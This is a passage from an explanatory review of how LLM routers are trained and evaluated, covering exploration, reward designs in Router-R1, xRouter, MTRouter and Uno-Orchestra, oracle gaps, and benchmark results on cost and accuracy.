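|---|---|---|
| Easy requests handled | 900 | 100 |
| Hard requests handled | 100 | 900 |
| Success rate in the record | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Success rate if it handled everything | 62.5% | 88.5% |

The cheap model has the better average in the record, although it is worse on both kinds of request. A router trained on these averages would send every request to the cheap model.

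If the router can tell easy requests from hard ones, it can compare the models within each kind and the bias disappears. The bias remains if the old choices depended on something missing from the record, such as users switching to the expensive model when they knew a problem was difficult. The standard correction is to divide each outcome by the probability of the choice that produced it. Here the cheap model had a 10% chance of getting a hard request, so each hard request it handled counts ten times. Its 855 successes on easy requests and 30 on hard ones then give (855/0.9 + 30/0.1)/2,000, the correct 62.5%. The operator must have recorded those probabilities, and none of them can be zero. If the cheap model never received a hard request, there are no outcomes to weight and its success rate on hard requests can't be estimated this way.

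### Why a router has to explore

A router that always picks the model with the highest estimated success rate can get stuck on a worse model. Suppose an established model succeeds 80% of the time, a new one would succeed 90% of the time, and the new one gets a single trial. That trial has a 10% chance of failing. If it fails, the new model's estimated success rate is zero, so the router never calls it again and the estimate is never corrected. Estimates that are too high get corrected because the router keeps calling the model and recording its failures, but correcting estimates that are too low requires exploration, which means sometimes choosing a model that currently looks worse. When that model really is worse, exploration causes more of the users' tasks to fail.

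Tsai and Tran (2026), in *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB*, used a method that explores where the router is most uncertain. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". A neural network predicts a reward μ(x, a) for request x and model a, and the router adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = μ(x, a) + β √(gᵀ A⁻¹ g)

Here g is the network's internal description of this pairing of request and model. The matrix A accumulates the descriptions of all past choices, and β sets how strongly the router explores. The bonus is large for pairings unlike those the router has tried and shrinks as the router tries similar ones.

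In the simplest case, g only identifies the model. With Tsai and Tran's settings, the bonus after n trials is then 1/√(n + 1). An established model with a predicted reward of 0.62 after 99 trials gets a bonus of 0.10 and scores 0.72. A newer one with a prediction of 0.50 after three trials gets a bonus of 0.50 and scores 1.00, so the router tries it next. If its prediction is still 0.50 after 24 trials, its score falls to 0.70 and the router goes back to the established model. Tsai and Tran also trained a second output, which switches the bonus off for requests where it predicts that exploring won't help.

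Their reward multiplies quality by a discount for cost:

reward = quality × exp(−λ × normalised cost)

An answer of zero quality therefore earns nothing, however cheap it was.

Tsai and Tran tested the router by replaying 36,497 requests from RouterBench with 11 models. The benchmark contains every model's result, but the router received only the result for the model it chose. It processed the requests in 20 batches and was retrained after each one. Its average reward was about 0.59 to 0.61, compared with 0.51 to 0.53 for always choosing the cheapest option and 0.31 to 0.33 for choosing at random. It spent about a third as much as a reference policy that always chose the highest-quality option, though Tsai and Tran note that a clear gap in quality remained.

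A version of RouteLLM scored only 0.35 to 0.36, but it was a weak baseline because Tsai and Tran let it choose between just two models, those with the highest and lowest average reward in the pool. Always choosing the better of the two would probably have scored at least as well as the cheapest option did. They also report no results for the same network without the exploration bonus, or for the single model with the highest average reward. Their experiment shows that a router can learn from partial feedback, but not how much exploration contributed.

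A router can also explore by keeping some randomness in its choices. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Implicit Cost-Performance Preferences via Meta-Learning*, Zeng, Tang and Ding (2026) add a term to the training objective that rewards the policy for spreading its choices across models. For two models, this term is largest at an even split and close to zero when one gets nearly all the traffic. Their router also learns how much each user is willing to pay for quality by asking them to choose between two answers with their prices shown.

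### Router-R1's reward

Some questions need more than one model call. To find out which of two films had the older director, a router might query one model for the directors' names and another for their birth dates. *Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) uses a language model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as the router. It alternates between writing out its reasoning and calling another model, up to four times, and adds each reply to its working text before writing the final answer.

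They trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward in three parts:

reward = R_format + (1 − α) × R_outcome + α × R_cost

- R_format is 0 if the router's text has the required structure and −1 if it does not.
- R_outcome is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the answer key and 0 otherwise.
- R_cost runs from 0 for expensive calls to 1 for cheap ones. The raw cost is the called model's price per token times the number of tokens it writes. Training takes the square root, rescales it against the last 1,000 calls, and subtracts the result from 1.

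The number α is the cost weight. If the format is wrong, the other two parts of the reward become zero, so the router cannot earn the cost reward with low-cost but malformed output. A wrong answer in the correct format still earns the cost reward.

Zhang, Feng and You trained Router-R1 on 14,000 questions from two question sets and tested it on those two and five others, using 500 questions from most of them. The pool held six open models of different sizes. For the baseline routers, they ran every model several times on each training question and recorded the outcomes in a table. They did not count cost in their main results. Router-R1 gave an exactly correct answer to 41.6% of questions on average, compared with 33.8% for always calling the largest model. The trained single-choice baselines all scored lower than the largest model, with the best at 31.4% and the nearest-neighbour router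 at 26.5%.

Router-R1 also spent much more. On four of the question sets, Zhang, Feng and You report costs in a common unit and vary the cost weight. The averages over those four sets are:

| Policy | Exact matches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Router-R1, α = 0 | 39.0% | 134.6 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.6 | 38.9% | 116.0 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.7 | 27.2% | 27.0 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.8 | 25.8% | 25.9 |
| Router-R1, α = 0.9 | 22.9% | 5.7 |
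| Largest model, one call | 30.1% | 19.5 |

Without a cost penalty, Router-R1 spent about seven times as much as a single call to the largest model and scored nine points higher. At α = 0.7, it spent more than the largest model but got fewer answers right. The gains in the main test therefore came from making more or longer calls as well as from choosing models well. Accuracy falls sharply between α = 0.6 and 0.7, so an operator who wants a compromise between cost and accuracy would have to test values in that range.

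With cost switched on, the router often worked as a cascade, starting with a small model, though nobody had programmed it to do so.

### xRouter's reward, and the cheap failure it prevents

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *xRouter*, trained a router with seven billion parameters that can either answer a question itself or call other models. Their reward is

reward = success × (K − λ × cost)

where success is 1 or 0, K is a fixed bonus and cost is the total for all calls. A failure earns nothing whatever it cost. Among successes, the cheaper one earns more.

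The difference from simply subtracting cost shows up on hard requests. Suppose a call to a cheap model costs 0.05 and always fails, while a call to a strong model costs 0.80 and succeeds 35% of the time. Let K be 1 and λ be 0.5. For Router-R1, let the cost weight α be 0.5 and R_cost be one minus the cost.

| Result | Success − λ × cost | Router-R1 | xRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap call fails | −0.025 | 0.475 | 0 |
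| Strong call fails | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Strong call succeeds | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Strong call, on average** | −0.05 | 0.275 | 0.21 |

Under plain subtraction, a call to the cheap model that is certain to fail earns a higher average reward (−0.025) than a call to the strong model (−0.05), so training pushes the router towards the cheap model. Router-R1's formula has the same effect when α is above about 0.32. With xRouter's reward, a call that is certain to fail earns 0, and a call with any chance of success earns more on average, as long as λ times the cost stays below K.

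Subtracting a call's cost from the expected value of success ignores the harm a wrong answer does to a user who relies on it. The subtraction can still be reasonable. If a success is worth 1 and a call effectively costs 0.40, a 35% chance of success is not worth the cost, and an operator might sensibly decline to make the call. But a router returns the cheap wrong answer instead of declining.

xRouter's reward has its own blind spot, because it treats a cheap failure and an expensive one alike. On requests that no model can solve, the router has no reason to save money. It can also still give up success to cut costs. If the cheap model in the example succeeded 35% of the time and the strong one 55%, the cheap call would earn 0.341 on average and the strong one 0.33, so the router would accept a 20-point drop in success.

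For training, Qian and colleagues mixed easy, medium and hard reasoning tasks and added small talk and simple factual questions, so that the router would learn when it could answer by itself. They also varied the prices and the list of available models to stop it from memorising them. They trained three versions with different cost penalties, and the middle one generally gave the best balance. In one test, they compared it with untrained models acting as routers over the same pool of 12. Averaged with equal weight over eight mathematics and programming tests, the results are:

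| Model acting as router | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 39.0% | $0.0094 |
| xRouter (the same model, trained) | 72.6% | $0.0058 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.1% | $0.0031 |
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | $0.0273 |

Training nearly doubled the model's accuracy and cut the cost by more than a third. Qian and colleagues emphasise that xRouter comes close to GPT-5's accuracy at about a fifth of the cost. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, comes almost as close at about half of xRouter's cost. A random mix of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5 would score about 71.5% at the same cost as xRouter, so the trained router beats random routing by about one point. The GPT models mostly answered the questions themselves instead of calling other models, so their results are close to single-model results.

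A second test compared xRouter with single models on six other benchmarks. GPT-5-mini, which was in xRouter's pool, beat the middle version of xRouter on five of the six at a similar or lower cost. On GPQA, for instance, it scored 76.8% to xRouter's 71.7%. The exception was LiveCodeBench, a programming test on which xRouter scored 67.7% and GPT-5-mini 28.3%. GPT-5 scored only 17.6% there, and other models that reason at length before answering also did badly, so a problem in the test set-up probably affected the single models' scores.

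Qian and colleagues report that their router did not learn to switch models in response to intermediate results or refine an answer over several calls, as they had hoped. Instead, it settled into reading the question, picking a model and formatting the reply. A higher cost penalty did not always lower the cost. The researchers conclude that for many applications, the savings may not justify the extra complexity compared with using one capable model.

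### Credit assignment over a long task

An agent repairing software or researching a question may make dozens of model calls before a verifier checks the result. If the task fails, the verifier does not show which call caused the failure. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose 19 of 20 routing choices were sound and one led a model to delete a file it needed. A training method that uses only the final result will discourage all 20. These errors average out over many runs, because sound choices appear more often in successful runs, but this can take a lot of data.

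The amount of data needed to train a router depends on how much one choice changes the result. Suppose using a better model for one step raises the success rate from 50% to 55%. A developer needs about 800 runs with each model in comparable situations to measure that difference with a standard error of 2.5 points, or half the effect. If using the better model for the whole task raises the success rate by 30 points, about 22 runs with each model would give a standard error of 15 points, which is also half the effect.

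Learning from outcomes is simpler when a router picks one model at the start and keeps it for the whole task. Each task then has one choice and one outcome, so the developer doesn't have to divide credit among several choices and can use an outcome table or a bandit method, as for a single question. According to *Partial Routing* (2026), most learned routers that work on whole tasks train on measured outcomes in this way. Its example is Agent-as-a-Router, which chooses a model for each coding task and stores the verified outcomes in a memory. The drawback is that an expensive model chosen for one difficult step also handles all the routine ones.

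Developers can assign credit to individual steps in several ways, most of which require extra computation or labelling. They can restart a run from the same point many times with each model and compare the results, which multiplies the number of calls. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for training agents, lists other ways, including human labels for each step and a second network that learns to estimate progress.

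### Predicting the final score at every turn

In *MTRouter*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a router that chooses a model at every turn but learns only from records of finished runs. They collected 29,693 runs for about $1,620. In some runs a single model did the whole task, and in others a program picked a model at random at every turn. A small network then learned to predict a run's final score from the history so far and the model called next. When deployed, the router calls the model with the highest predicted score.

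The random runs make it possible to assign credit to individual model choices. A random choice at turn 12 doesn't depend on how well the run was going, so if runs in similar situations end better after one model than after another, the choice of model is the likely reason. However, the prediction is for a run that continues like those in the records, with random choices or a single model. The router's own later choices should be better than random, so the value of a call now may differ from the prediction.

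MTRouter also subtracts penalties for errors such as commands that the software could not read. The training target at turn t is

final score − the sum of penalties from turn t onwards

so a choice takes no blame for errors made before it. Late errors count for more because there is less time to recover. The formula has no separate cost term. Every run had a spending limit and a turn limit, and the developers reason that waste already shows up as a lower final score.

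They tested MTRouter on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments with scores from −100 to 100, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions that the models could research on the web. The results are averages over three repeats:

| Policy | ScienceWorld score | Total cost | Humanity's Last Exam accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTRouter | 53.8 | $5.7 | 26.0% | $35.0 |
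| GPT-5 throughout | 48.4 | $13.9 | 25.1% | $61.8 |
| Router-R1, retrained | 42.1 | $12.6 | 24.2% | $51.9 |
| AvengersPro (one choice per task) | 36.8 | $4.1 | 23.7% | $47.5 |
| EmbedLLM (one choice per task) | 30.4 | $5.6 | 24.8% | $61.4 |
| Random choice every turn | 21.7 | $3.9 | 20.0% | $16.9 |

On ScienceWorld, MTRouter beat both GPT-5 and any random mix of single models. Randomly assigning each whole task to GPT-5 or GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the very cheap models, would score about 35 at MTRouter's cost. On Humanity's Last Exam, MTRouter and GPT-5 differ in accuracy by no more than the variation between repeated runs, so MTRouter's advantage there is its lower cost. MTRouter switched models less often than Router-R1 and was less likely to switch in response to a temporary error.

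MTRouter did better than the routers that choose once per task, but this doesn't settle whether choosing every turn is better in general, because those routers use different learning methods and choose from the opening request alone. A fairer comparison would train MTRouter's own predictor to choose only once. Zhang, Li and colleagues also ran tests on kinds of ScienceWorld task absent from the training data. MTRouter still came first, but it scored only 9.9, while GPT-5 scored 4.9.

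### Splitting a task and rewarding each turn

Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a router that can also divide a task into parts (*Uno-Orchestra*). The router either answers directly or writes a plan and assigns each part a model and a method, such as running code or searching documents. Independent parts run at the same time. The router then reads the results and decides whether to revise the plan, repair a part or finish.

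The router's reward for a correct final answer is (1 − α) + α × (1 − cost), with α at 0.1. This simplifies to 1 − α × cost, which is xRouter's reward with K = 1 and λ = 0.1. Unlike xRouter's, this reward also gives a failed attempt up to 0.10 if the plan is well formed, so the router gets some guidance on tasks it never solves. A correct answer receives at least 0.90, so a low-cost failure never scores higher than a correct answer.

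Uno-Orchestra runs each task eight times to decide how much credit each turn gets. It compares each turn with turns of the same type at the same stage in the other runs. An ordinary version of this training method compares the eight final rewards and gives every turn in a run the same credit. Uno-Orchestra also adds small rewards or penalties for things such as whether a plan is valid, and gives earlier turns a smaller share of the final reward.

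Before reinforcement learning, the router learned from 61,201 examples in which a stronger model had split up and solved tasks that the untrained router could not. Qian and colleagues had suggested demonstrations of this kind after xRouter failed to discover such strategies by itself. Cui and colleagues measured each stage on 13 benchmarks in mathematics, code, knowledge, reading and tool use:

| Stage of training | Accuracy | Cost per question |
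|---|---|---|
| Untrained router | 48.1% | $0.179 |
| After demonstrations | 61.3% | $0.169 |
| After training with one reward per run | 74.5% | $0.161 |
| After adding runs that branch from a shared beginning | 76.0% | $0.171 |
| After adding credit for each turn | 77.0% | $0.101 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the demonstrations and from training on the final result alone. Giving credit for each turn raised accuracy by only one point, but it cut the cost by about 40%, which Cui and colleagues attribute to fewer redundant calls.

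Cui and colleagues report that the finished router is about 16% more accurate in relative terms, or about 11 percentage points, than AgentOrchestra, the best rival system that divides tasks between several agents. AgentOrchestra cost $1.21 per question. They also ran xRouter on the 13 benchmarks, where it averaged about 53% at a cost of $0.25. Router-R1 did far worse in their tests, scoring 12.1% on code, but it spent only $0.0005 per question, so it can hardly have used the expensive models in the pool.

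Another experiment by Cui and colleagues suggests that routers can learn to prefer models with famous names. During training, Uno-Orchestra received only numbers for the models, and these changed from task to task, so it had to choose models based on their results. When the researchers gave an earlier version of the router the real names, accuracy rose by less than one point in each subject area, while the cost rose from $0.16 to $0.82 per question.

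## How much a perfect choice of model could gain

In the earlier example of 100 tasks, the oracle solved 95 and the best single model solved 85. This oracle gap of 10 tasks overstates the improvement that any router could deliver. The oracle sees the results before it chooses. It also benefits from an attempt by every model in the pool, while a router gets only one attempt, by the model it picked. This gives the oracle a further advantage when a model's answers vary from run to run.

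### The oracle gap, the pre-answer gain and the realised gain

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, separate three gains over the best single model, whose average success rate they write as p*:

- The oracle gap is the probability that at least one model is right, minus p*.
- The pre-answer gain is the most that any router could add by using a stated set of information, Z, that is available before any model answers. Z might be the text of the request.
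- The realised gain is what a particular trained router adds on new tasks.

Let μ_m(Z) be the probability that model m is right, given Z. An ideal router picks the model with the highest μ_m(Z) each time, so

pre-answer gain = E[max_m μ_m(Z)] − p*

where E is the average over all requests.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 tasks in the example involve spreadsheets, and that this is all the router can tell about a task:

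| | Cheap model solves | Dear model solves | At least one solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 spreadsheet tasks | 16 | 12 | 18 |
| 80 other tasks | 54 | 73 | 77 |
| All 100 tasks | 70 | 85 | 95 |

The best policy sends the spreadsheet tasks to the cheap model and the rest to the expensive one, and solves 16 + 73 = 89 tasks. The pre-answer gain is therefore 4 of the 10 points in the oracle gap. The other 6 points come from tasks that look the same to the router but are solved by different models.

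Shihab and colleagues prove that, for any Z,

0 ≤ pre-answer gain ≤ oracle gap

The pre-answer gain cannot be negative because an ideal router could ignore Z and always call the best single model. It is zero if that model is the best choice for every value of Z. It cannot exceed the oracle gap because, in any group of tasks, the share that at least one model gets right is never smaller than the share that any particular model gets right. The gain equals the oracle gap only if Z always lets the router pick a model that succeeds when one exists.

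The realised gain can be negative because a trained router relies on estimates, which can be wrong. In the example, the router might correctly learn to send spreadsheet tasks to the cheap model, which gains 4 tasks. But it might also send the cheap model 10 more tasks because that model did well on a handful of short requests. If the cheap model solves 4 of these and the expensive model would have solved 9, the router solves 84 tasks in total, one fewer than the best single model. A router can also do worse when new tasks differ from those it learned from. A disappointing router does not prove that the pre-answer gain is small, since a better training method might get more out of the same information.

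### What randomness adds to the oracle

Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of solving any given request, independently of each other. Both fail 25% of the time, so the oracle scores 75%. A router that commits to one model scores 50%, whichever it picks. The 25-point oracle gap is due entirely to chance, so a router can't learn to close it.

In general, if model m solves a given request with probability p_m, the chance that at least one of M models solves it is

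1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_M)

With ten models that each succeed 10% of the time, this comes to 65%, while a router would still score 10%.

The formula holds when the models' answers to a request are independent, meaning that the random choices behind one answer are unrelated to those behind another. An analyst has to apply it to each request separately and then average the results. For example, if two models both always solve one task and both always fail another, each has an average success rate of 50%. Applying the formula to those averages would give an any-correct rate (the share of tasks that at least one model solves) of 75%, but the actual rate is 50%.

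Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, shows that without independence, the any-correct rate can lie anywhere between the highest p_m and the sum of all the p_m, capped at 100%. For the two models in the example, it ranges from 50%, if they always succeed and fail together, to 100%, if one succeeds exactly when the other fails.

Chen uses this to split the oracle gap into two parts at the one-model ceiling, which is the score of a hypothetical router that knows every model's true chance of success on each request and picks the model with the highest. No router that commits to one model before that model answers can do better on average. The randomness premium is the rest of the gap, from the ceiling to the any-correct rate. If the models' answers are independent, the premium on a request equals the chance that the best model fails multiplied by the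 chance that at least one other model succeeds. For the two 50% models, that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 points.

The one-model ceiling does not apply to a cascade, which can collect part of the premium because it may call more than one model.

### Chen's measurement on 11 models

To estimate the premium, Chen used 30 stored responses to each question from each of 11 open models, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The questions were 500 from GSM8K, 500 competition problems known as MATH-500, and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. The any-correct rate in this table assumes independent answers:

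| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 96.320% | 82.627% | 50.421% |
| One-model ceiling | 98.980% | 87.713% | 82.694% |
| Any-correct rate | 99.351% | 91.255% | 87.794% |
| Ceiling minus best single model | 2.660 points | 5.087 points | 32.273 points |
| Randomness premium | 0.371 points | 3.542 points | 5.100 points |

Each premium is the gap between two hypothetical policies. One, the oracle, calls all 11 models once per question and keeps any correct answer, and the other makes the best possible single call. No one-call router can close this gap, because that would take 11 calls per question and someone who already knew the answer. The premium accounts for 41% of the distance between the best single model and the oracle on MATH-500, and for 12% and 14% on the other two benchmarks.

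The premium came from 13 of 500 questions on GSM8K, 113 of 500 on MATH-500 and 73 of 198 on GPQA-Diamond. It averaged about 14 to 16 points on those questions and was zero on the rest, usually because at least one model was right all 30 times. It also depends on the pool. On GPQA-Diamond, it was 0.55 points for three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and 7.73 points for the eight models from other families. If the models' answers were not independent, the full pool's premium could be anywhere from zero to 0.473 points on GSM8K, 4.787 on MATH-500 and 7.744 on GPQA-Diamond. When Chen paired the stored responses by run number instead of using the formula, the any-correct rates changed by less than 0.3 points.

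A router can't capture all of the other part of the gap either. Some of the 32-point difference on GPQA-Diamond may reflect lucky guesses rather than specialisation. The questions have four options, so blind guessing would score 25%, and eight of the 11 models scored below 30%. The models ran at a low temperature, a setting that makes their word choices less random, so a model that doesn't know an answer may give the same letter nearly every time, whether it is right or wrong. If each of the 11 models picked a letter at random for each question and always repeated it, at least one would be right on about 96% of questions. The one-model ceiling would include those lucky guesses as if they were ability, but a router could benefit from them only by predicting which model would guess right on which question.

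Chen also trained a nearest-neighbour router on 300 of the MATH-500 questions, used another 100 to choose the number of neighbours, and tested it on the last 100. The router scored 79.67%, compared with 80.03% for the single model that had done best in training. This realised gain of −0.37 points is too small to distinguish from zero on 100 questions. On the same questions, the one-model ceiling was 85.00% and the any-correct rate was 88.28%. The router was 8.6 points below the any-correct rate, but 3.3 of those points were randomness premium, which no one-call router could have recovered.

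An outcome table with one run per model can't show this split. Every success rate in it is 0 or 1, so the one-model ceiling equals the any-correct rate and the premium appears to be zero. On MATH-500, Chen's estimate of the premium averaged 2.37 points with five runs and reached 3.54 with all 30. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026), which concerns the choice between ways of running a single model, uses a simpler correction that counts an option as successful only if it is right in two independent runs. This reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. If three options each succeed half the time, at least one will be right twice in 58% of cases, but picking any one of them still gives a success rate of 50%.

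### How much of the gap routers recovered with small models

Shihab and colleagues measured the oracle gap and the realised gain on the same questions. Their pool held eight open models from six families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters each. They used 300 questions each from ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage) and MMLU, and 200 from GSM8K. The best router was a text encoder they trained to predict each model's chance of success separately.

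| Benchmark | Best single model | Best router | Oracle | Oracle gap | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 87.3% | 88.7% | 97.0% | 9.7 points | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag | 65.7% | 68.3% | 93.7% | 28.0 points | 9.3% |
| GSM8K | 66.0% | 67.5% | 86.0% | 20.0 points | 7.5% |
| MMLU | 60.7% | 63.0% | 91.3% | 30.7 points | 7.6% |

They had turned off random word choice, so a model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time. The randomness premium is then zero, and a router that perfectly predicted how each model responds to each prompt could in theory match the oracle. The routers fell short because these responses are hard to predict. Lu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the gap in their own tests, and suggest that a first attempt at a task could reveal difficulties that aren't apparent from the task's wording.

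Part of the gap probably reflects guessing. Three of the four benchmarks use four-option questions, and the two smallest models scored 24% and 30% on ARC-Challenge. If all eight models had picked answers at random, at least one would have been right on about 90% of questions. GSM8K has no answer options, and its gap was still 20 points. Grading errors can also create an apparent gap.

The evidence for the oracle gap is stronger than the evidence for gains from the routers. Shihab and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals that account for the best of eight models having been picked on the same test questions. For the oracle gap, every interval lies above zero, though the one for ARC-Challenge starts at only 1.6 points. They also calculated intervals for the gain from the best of 11 policies (the eight single models and three trained routers, including the text encoder). These run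 from 0 to 12.2 points on ARC-Challenge, 0 to 18.8 on HellaSwag, 0 to 20.9 on GSM8K and 0 to 17.5 on MMLU.

These intervals can't go below zero. The 11 policies include one for each model that always calls that model, so the best policy can't be worse than the best single model. If an interval starts at zero, the data are compatible with no gain from routing, but also with a large gain, because the intervals are wide. They are wide because the samples are small, the calculation allows for having picked the winner among both the models and the policies, and it compares the lowest plausible accuracy of the best policy with the highest plausible accuracy of the best single model.

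A question-by-question comparison is less cautious, but it still would not establish the router's advantage on every benchmark. The best router answered 4 more questions correctly than the best single model on ARC-Challenge and 3 more on GSM8K. Even if it also got right every question that the single model did, coin flips would produce results this one-sided 12.5% and 25% of the time. On HellaSwag and MMLU, where it was 8 and 7 questions ahead, the strength of the evidence depends on how many questions the single model got right and the router got wrong. Shihab and colleagues write in their abstract that "strong routers beat the best fixed model". This is true of their test questions, but their intervals do not establish it for new questions of the same kind.

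Calling all eight models and keeping the most confident model's answer made the one clear difference, and it reduced accuracy. On GSM8K, this corrected 16 of the best single model's errors but replaced 39 of its right answers with wrong ones, so accuracy fell from 66.0% to 54.5%.

### Larger models and harder tasks

These routers recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap in a pool of small models answering short questions. A pool of large models may have a smaller gap, because they fail fewer of the easy questions, or a more predictable one, if their strengths differ by subject. Tests on larger models suggest that the size of the gap depends heavily on how much of the benchmark the best model solves.

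Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, ran 21 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times each on 16 benchmarks. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which develops model routers. They estimated the one-model ceiling and corrected it for the upward bias from picking the best of several noisy averages. If all 21 models had a 50% chance of solving a task, the luckiest would on average score 79% over ten runs, so the uncorrected ceiling would be about 79% instead of 50%. The correction lowered the average ceiling from 89.4% to 88.8%, and the ceiling on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 53.6% to 49.1%.

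Another remedy is to choose the option using half of the runs and measure its success on the other half. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used this method to study how many answers to sample from one small model for each problem. The apparent gain from ideal choices was 14 to 17 points, but this method and a further check reduced it to a likely 10 to 14.

Fowler and colleagues' results break down the oracle gap for stronger models. Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the 16 benchmarks, tests agents on command-line tasks, and a single model handles each task from start to finish.

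| | Average of 16 benchmarks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% | 40.8% |
| One-model ceiling | 88.8% | 49.0% |
| Any model right, one attempt each | 91.7% | 57.4% |
| Any model right, ten attempts each | 95.2% | 74.2% |

On Terminal-Bench, about half of the 16.6-point oracle gap is randomness premium. The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", comes from the bottom row, where errors fall by 82% on average. Achieving that reduction would take 210 attempts per task and a free, perfect judge to pick the right answer. It would also raise the average cost per task from $0.17 to $9.34.

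Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, repeated the MATH-500 measurement with three models. Two of them, Nemotron Nano (9 billion parameters) and Nemotron Super (49 billion), were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each was right 96.1% of the time, compared with 76.2% for Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model that does not reason in this way. The one-model ceiling was 97.40%, only 1.27 points above always calling Nano, and the randomness premium was 0.588 points. The premium was six times as large for the earlier pool on the same problems, but Chen changed the models, the pool size and the settings together, so stronger models may not be the only reason for the drop.

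The test also showed that an oracle gap can appear without any differences between models. Calling each of the three models once gave an any-correct rate of 97.99%, and so did calling Nano three times. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (2026) likewise found that repeated sampling from one model reproduced a large oracle gap, and that selection methods without access to the right answers recovered little of it. Chance also affects the oracle's score when developers record only one answer per model. In Chen's test, that score ranged from 97.4% to 98.6% depending on which of the 30 runs supplied the answers. This spread is nearly as large as the 1.27 points an ideal router could add.

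The two reasoning models already solve nearly all of MATH-500, so the small gap there may not carry over to harder work, where the best model still fails often. In Fowler and colleagues' tests, a perfect choice of model would have scored 8 points higher than the best single model on Terminal-Bench and 13 points higher on BigCodeBench, but less than 1 point higher on TruthfulQA, where the best single model was already right 98.8% of the time.

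A pool can also save money when it can add little accuracy. On TruthfulQA, Fowler and colleagues estimate that ideal choices could match the best single model's accuracy at less than 1% of its cost. Across all 16 benchmarks, the average saving was 85%. These figures are upper bounds too, because they assume a router that knows each model's chance of success on every question. They are also less certain than the accuracy figures because costs vary more from run to run. Correction raised the estimated average cost of the most accurate choices from 5.42 to 8.30 cents per task.

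## What trained routers have gained in tests

Developers mostly test their routers against competing methods they set up themselves, so their results are hard to compare. Two groups of researchers have tested many routing methods on shared outcome tables, which gave every method the same models to choose from and the same questions to route.

### LLMRouterBench's accuracy results

Li and colleagues tested ten routers, nine from published research and one commercial, on results from 33 models and 21 datasets. One pool had 20 small models of similar size, tested on 15 datasets. A separate pool had 13 large models from eight providers, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, tested on ten datasets. The routers that needed training learned from 70% of the questions, and the researchers scored every router on the other 30%, repeating this with five random splits.

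| Policy | 20 small models | 13 large models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| Best single model | 68.0% (Qwen3-8B) | 66.0% (GPT-5) |
| Best router | 71.9% (Avengers) | 68.6% (Avengers-Pro) |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Oracle | 91.6% | 85.7% |

The best router beat the best single model by 3.9 points with the small models (17% of the oracle gap) and by 2.6 points with the large ones (13%). Li and colleagues describe the gain with large models as "up to 4%", which is the 2.6-point gain expressed in relative terms.

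A router could match the fourth row just by recognising which dataset a question came from and using the model that does best on that dataset. Neither of the best routers did quite that well. Li and colleagues conclude that much of the gain may come from coarse distinctions, such as telling mathematics from code. Avengers and Avengers-Pro make such distinctions by sorting the training questions into 64 clusters with similar embeddings, then routing each new question according to the models' records in its cluster. Some of the researchers behind LLMRouterBench also developed these two routers, so the routers' first place is not an independent result.

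Most of the gain with large models comes from one dataset, SWE-bench. The Avengers-Pro router beat GPT-5 by 18.5 points on its software-repair tasks, of which GPT-5 solved 16.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35.3%. Without SWE-bench, the average gain falls from 2.6 points to 0.9. If GPT-5 matched Claude on those tasks under a different test set-up, most of the router's advantage would disappear.

Avengers-Pro also beat GPT-5 on SimpleQA (short factual questions) and ArenaHard (open-ended requests), both scored by judges. On the other seven datasets, it trailed GPT-5 by 0.2 to 2.2 points. SWE-bench was therefore the only verifier-scored dataset on which the best router beat the best single model.

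### LLMRouterBench's cost results

Li and colleagues also recorded each policy's cost on the test questions. Qwen3-235B, an open model, cost about one-eighteenth as much as GPT-5. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the expected accuracy of splitting questions randomly between these two models at the same cost as each router.

| Policy | Accuracy | Cost | Random mix at that cost |
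|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B only | 55.7% | $7 | |
| Avengers-Pro, low-cost setting | 60.4% | $14 | 56.4% |
| HybridLLM | 57.6% | $19 | 56.7% |
| GraphRouter, balanced setting | 59.7% | $43 | 58.9% |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | $59 | 60.2% |
| Avengers-Pro, middle setting | 66.2% | $87 | 62.7% |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111 | 64.7% |
| Avengers-Pro, high-accuracy setting | 68.6% | $124 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 only | 66.0% | $126 | |

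The researchers tried 101 settings of Avengers-Pro's cost weight. The cheapest one that still matched GPT-5's accuracy cut the cost by 31.7%. They picked that setting using the test results, so an operator who has to choose one in advance should expect to do slightly worse. The router still has a large advantage over random mixing. At the low-cost setting, it reaches 60.4% accuracy for $14, while a random mix would cost about $61 to do as well.

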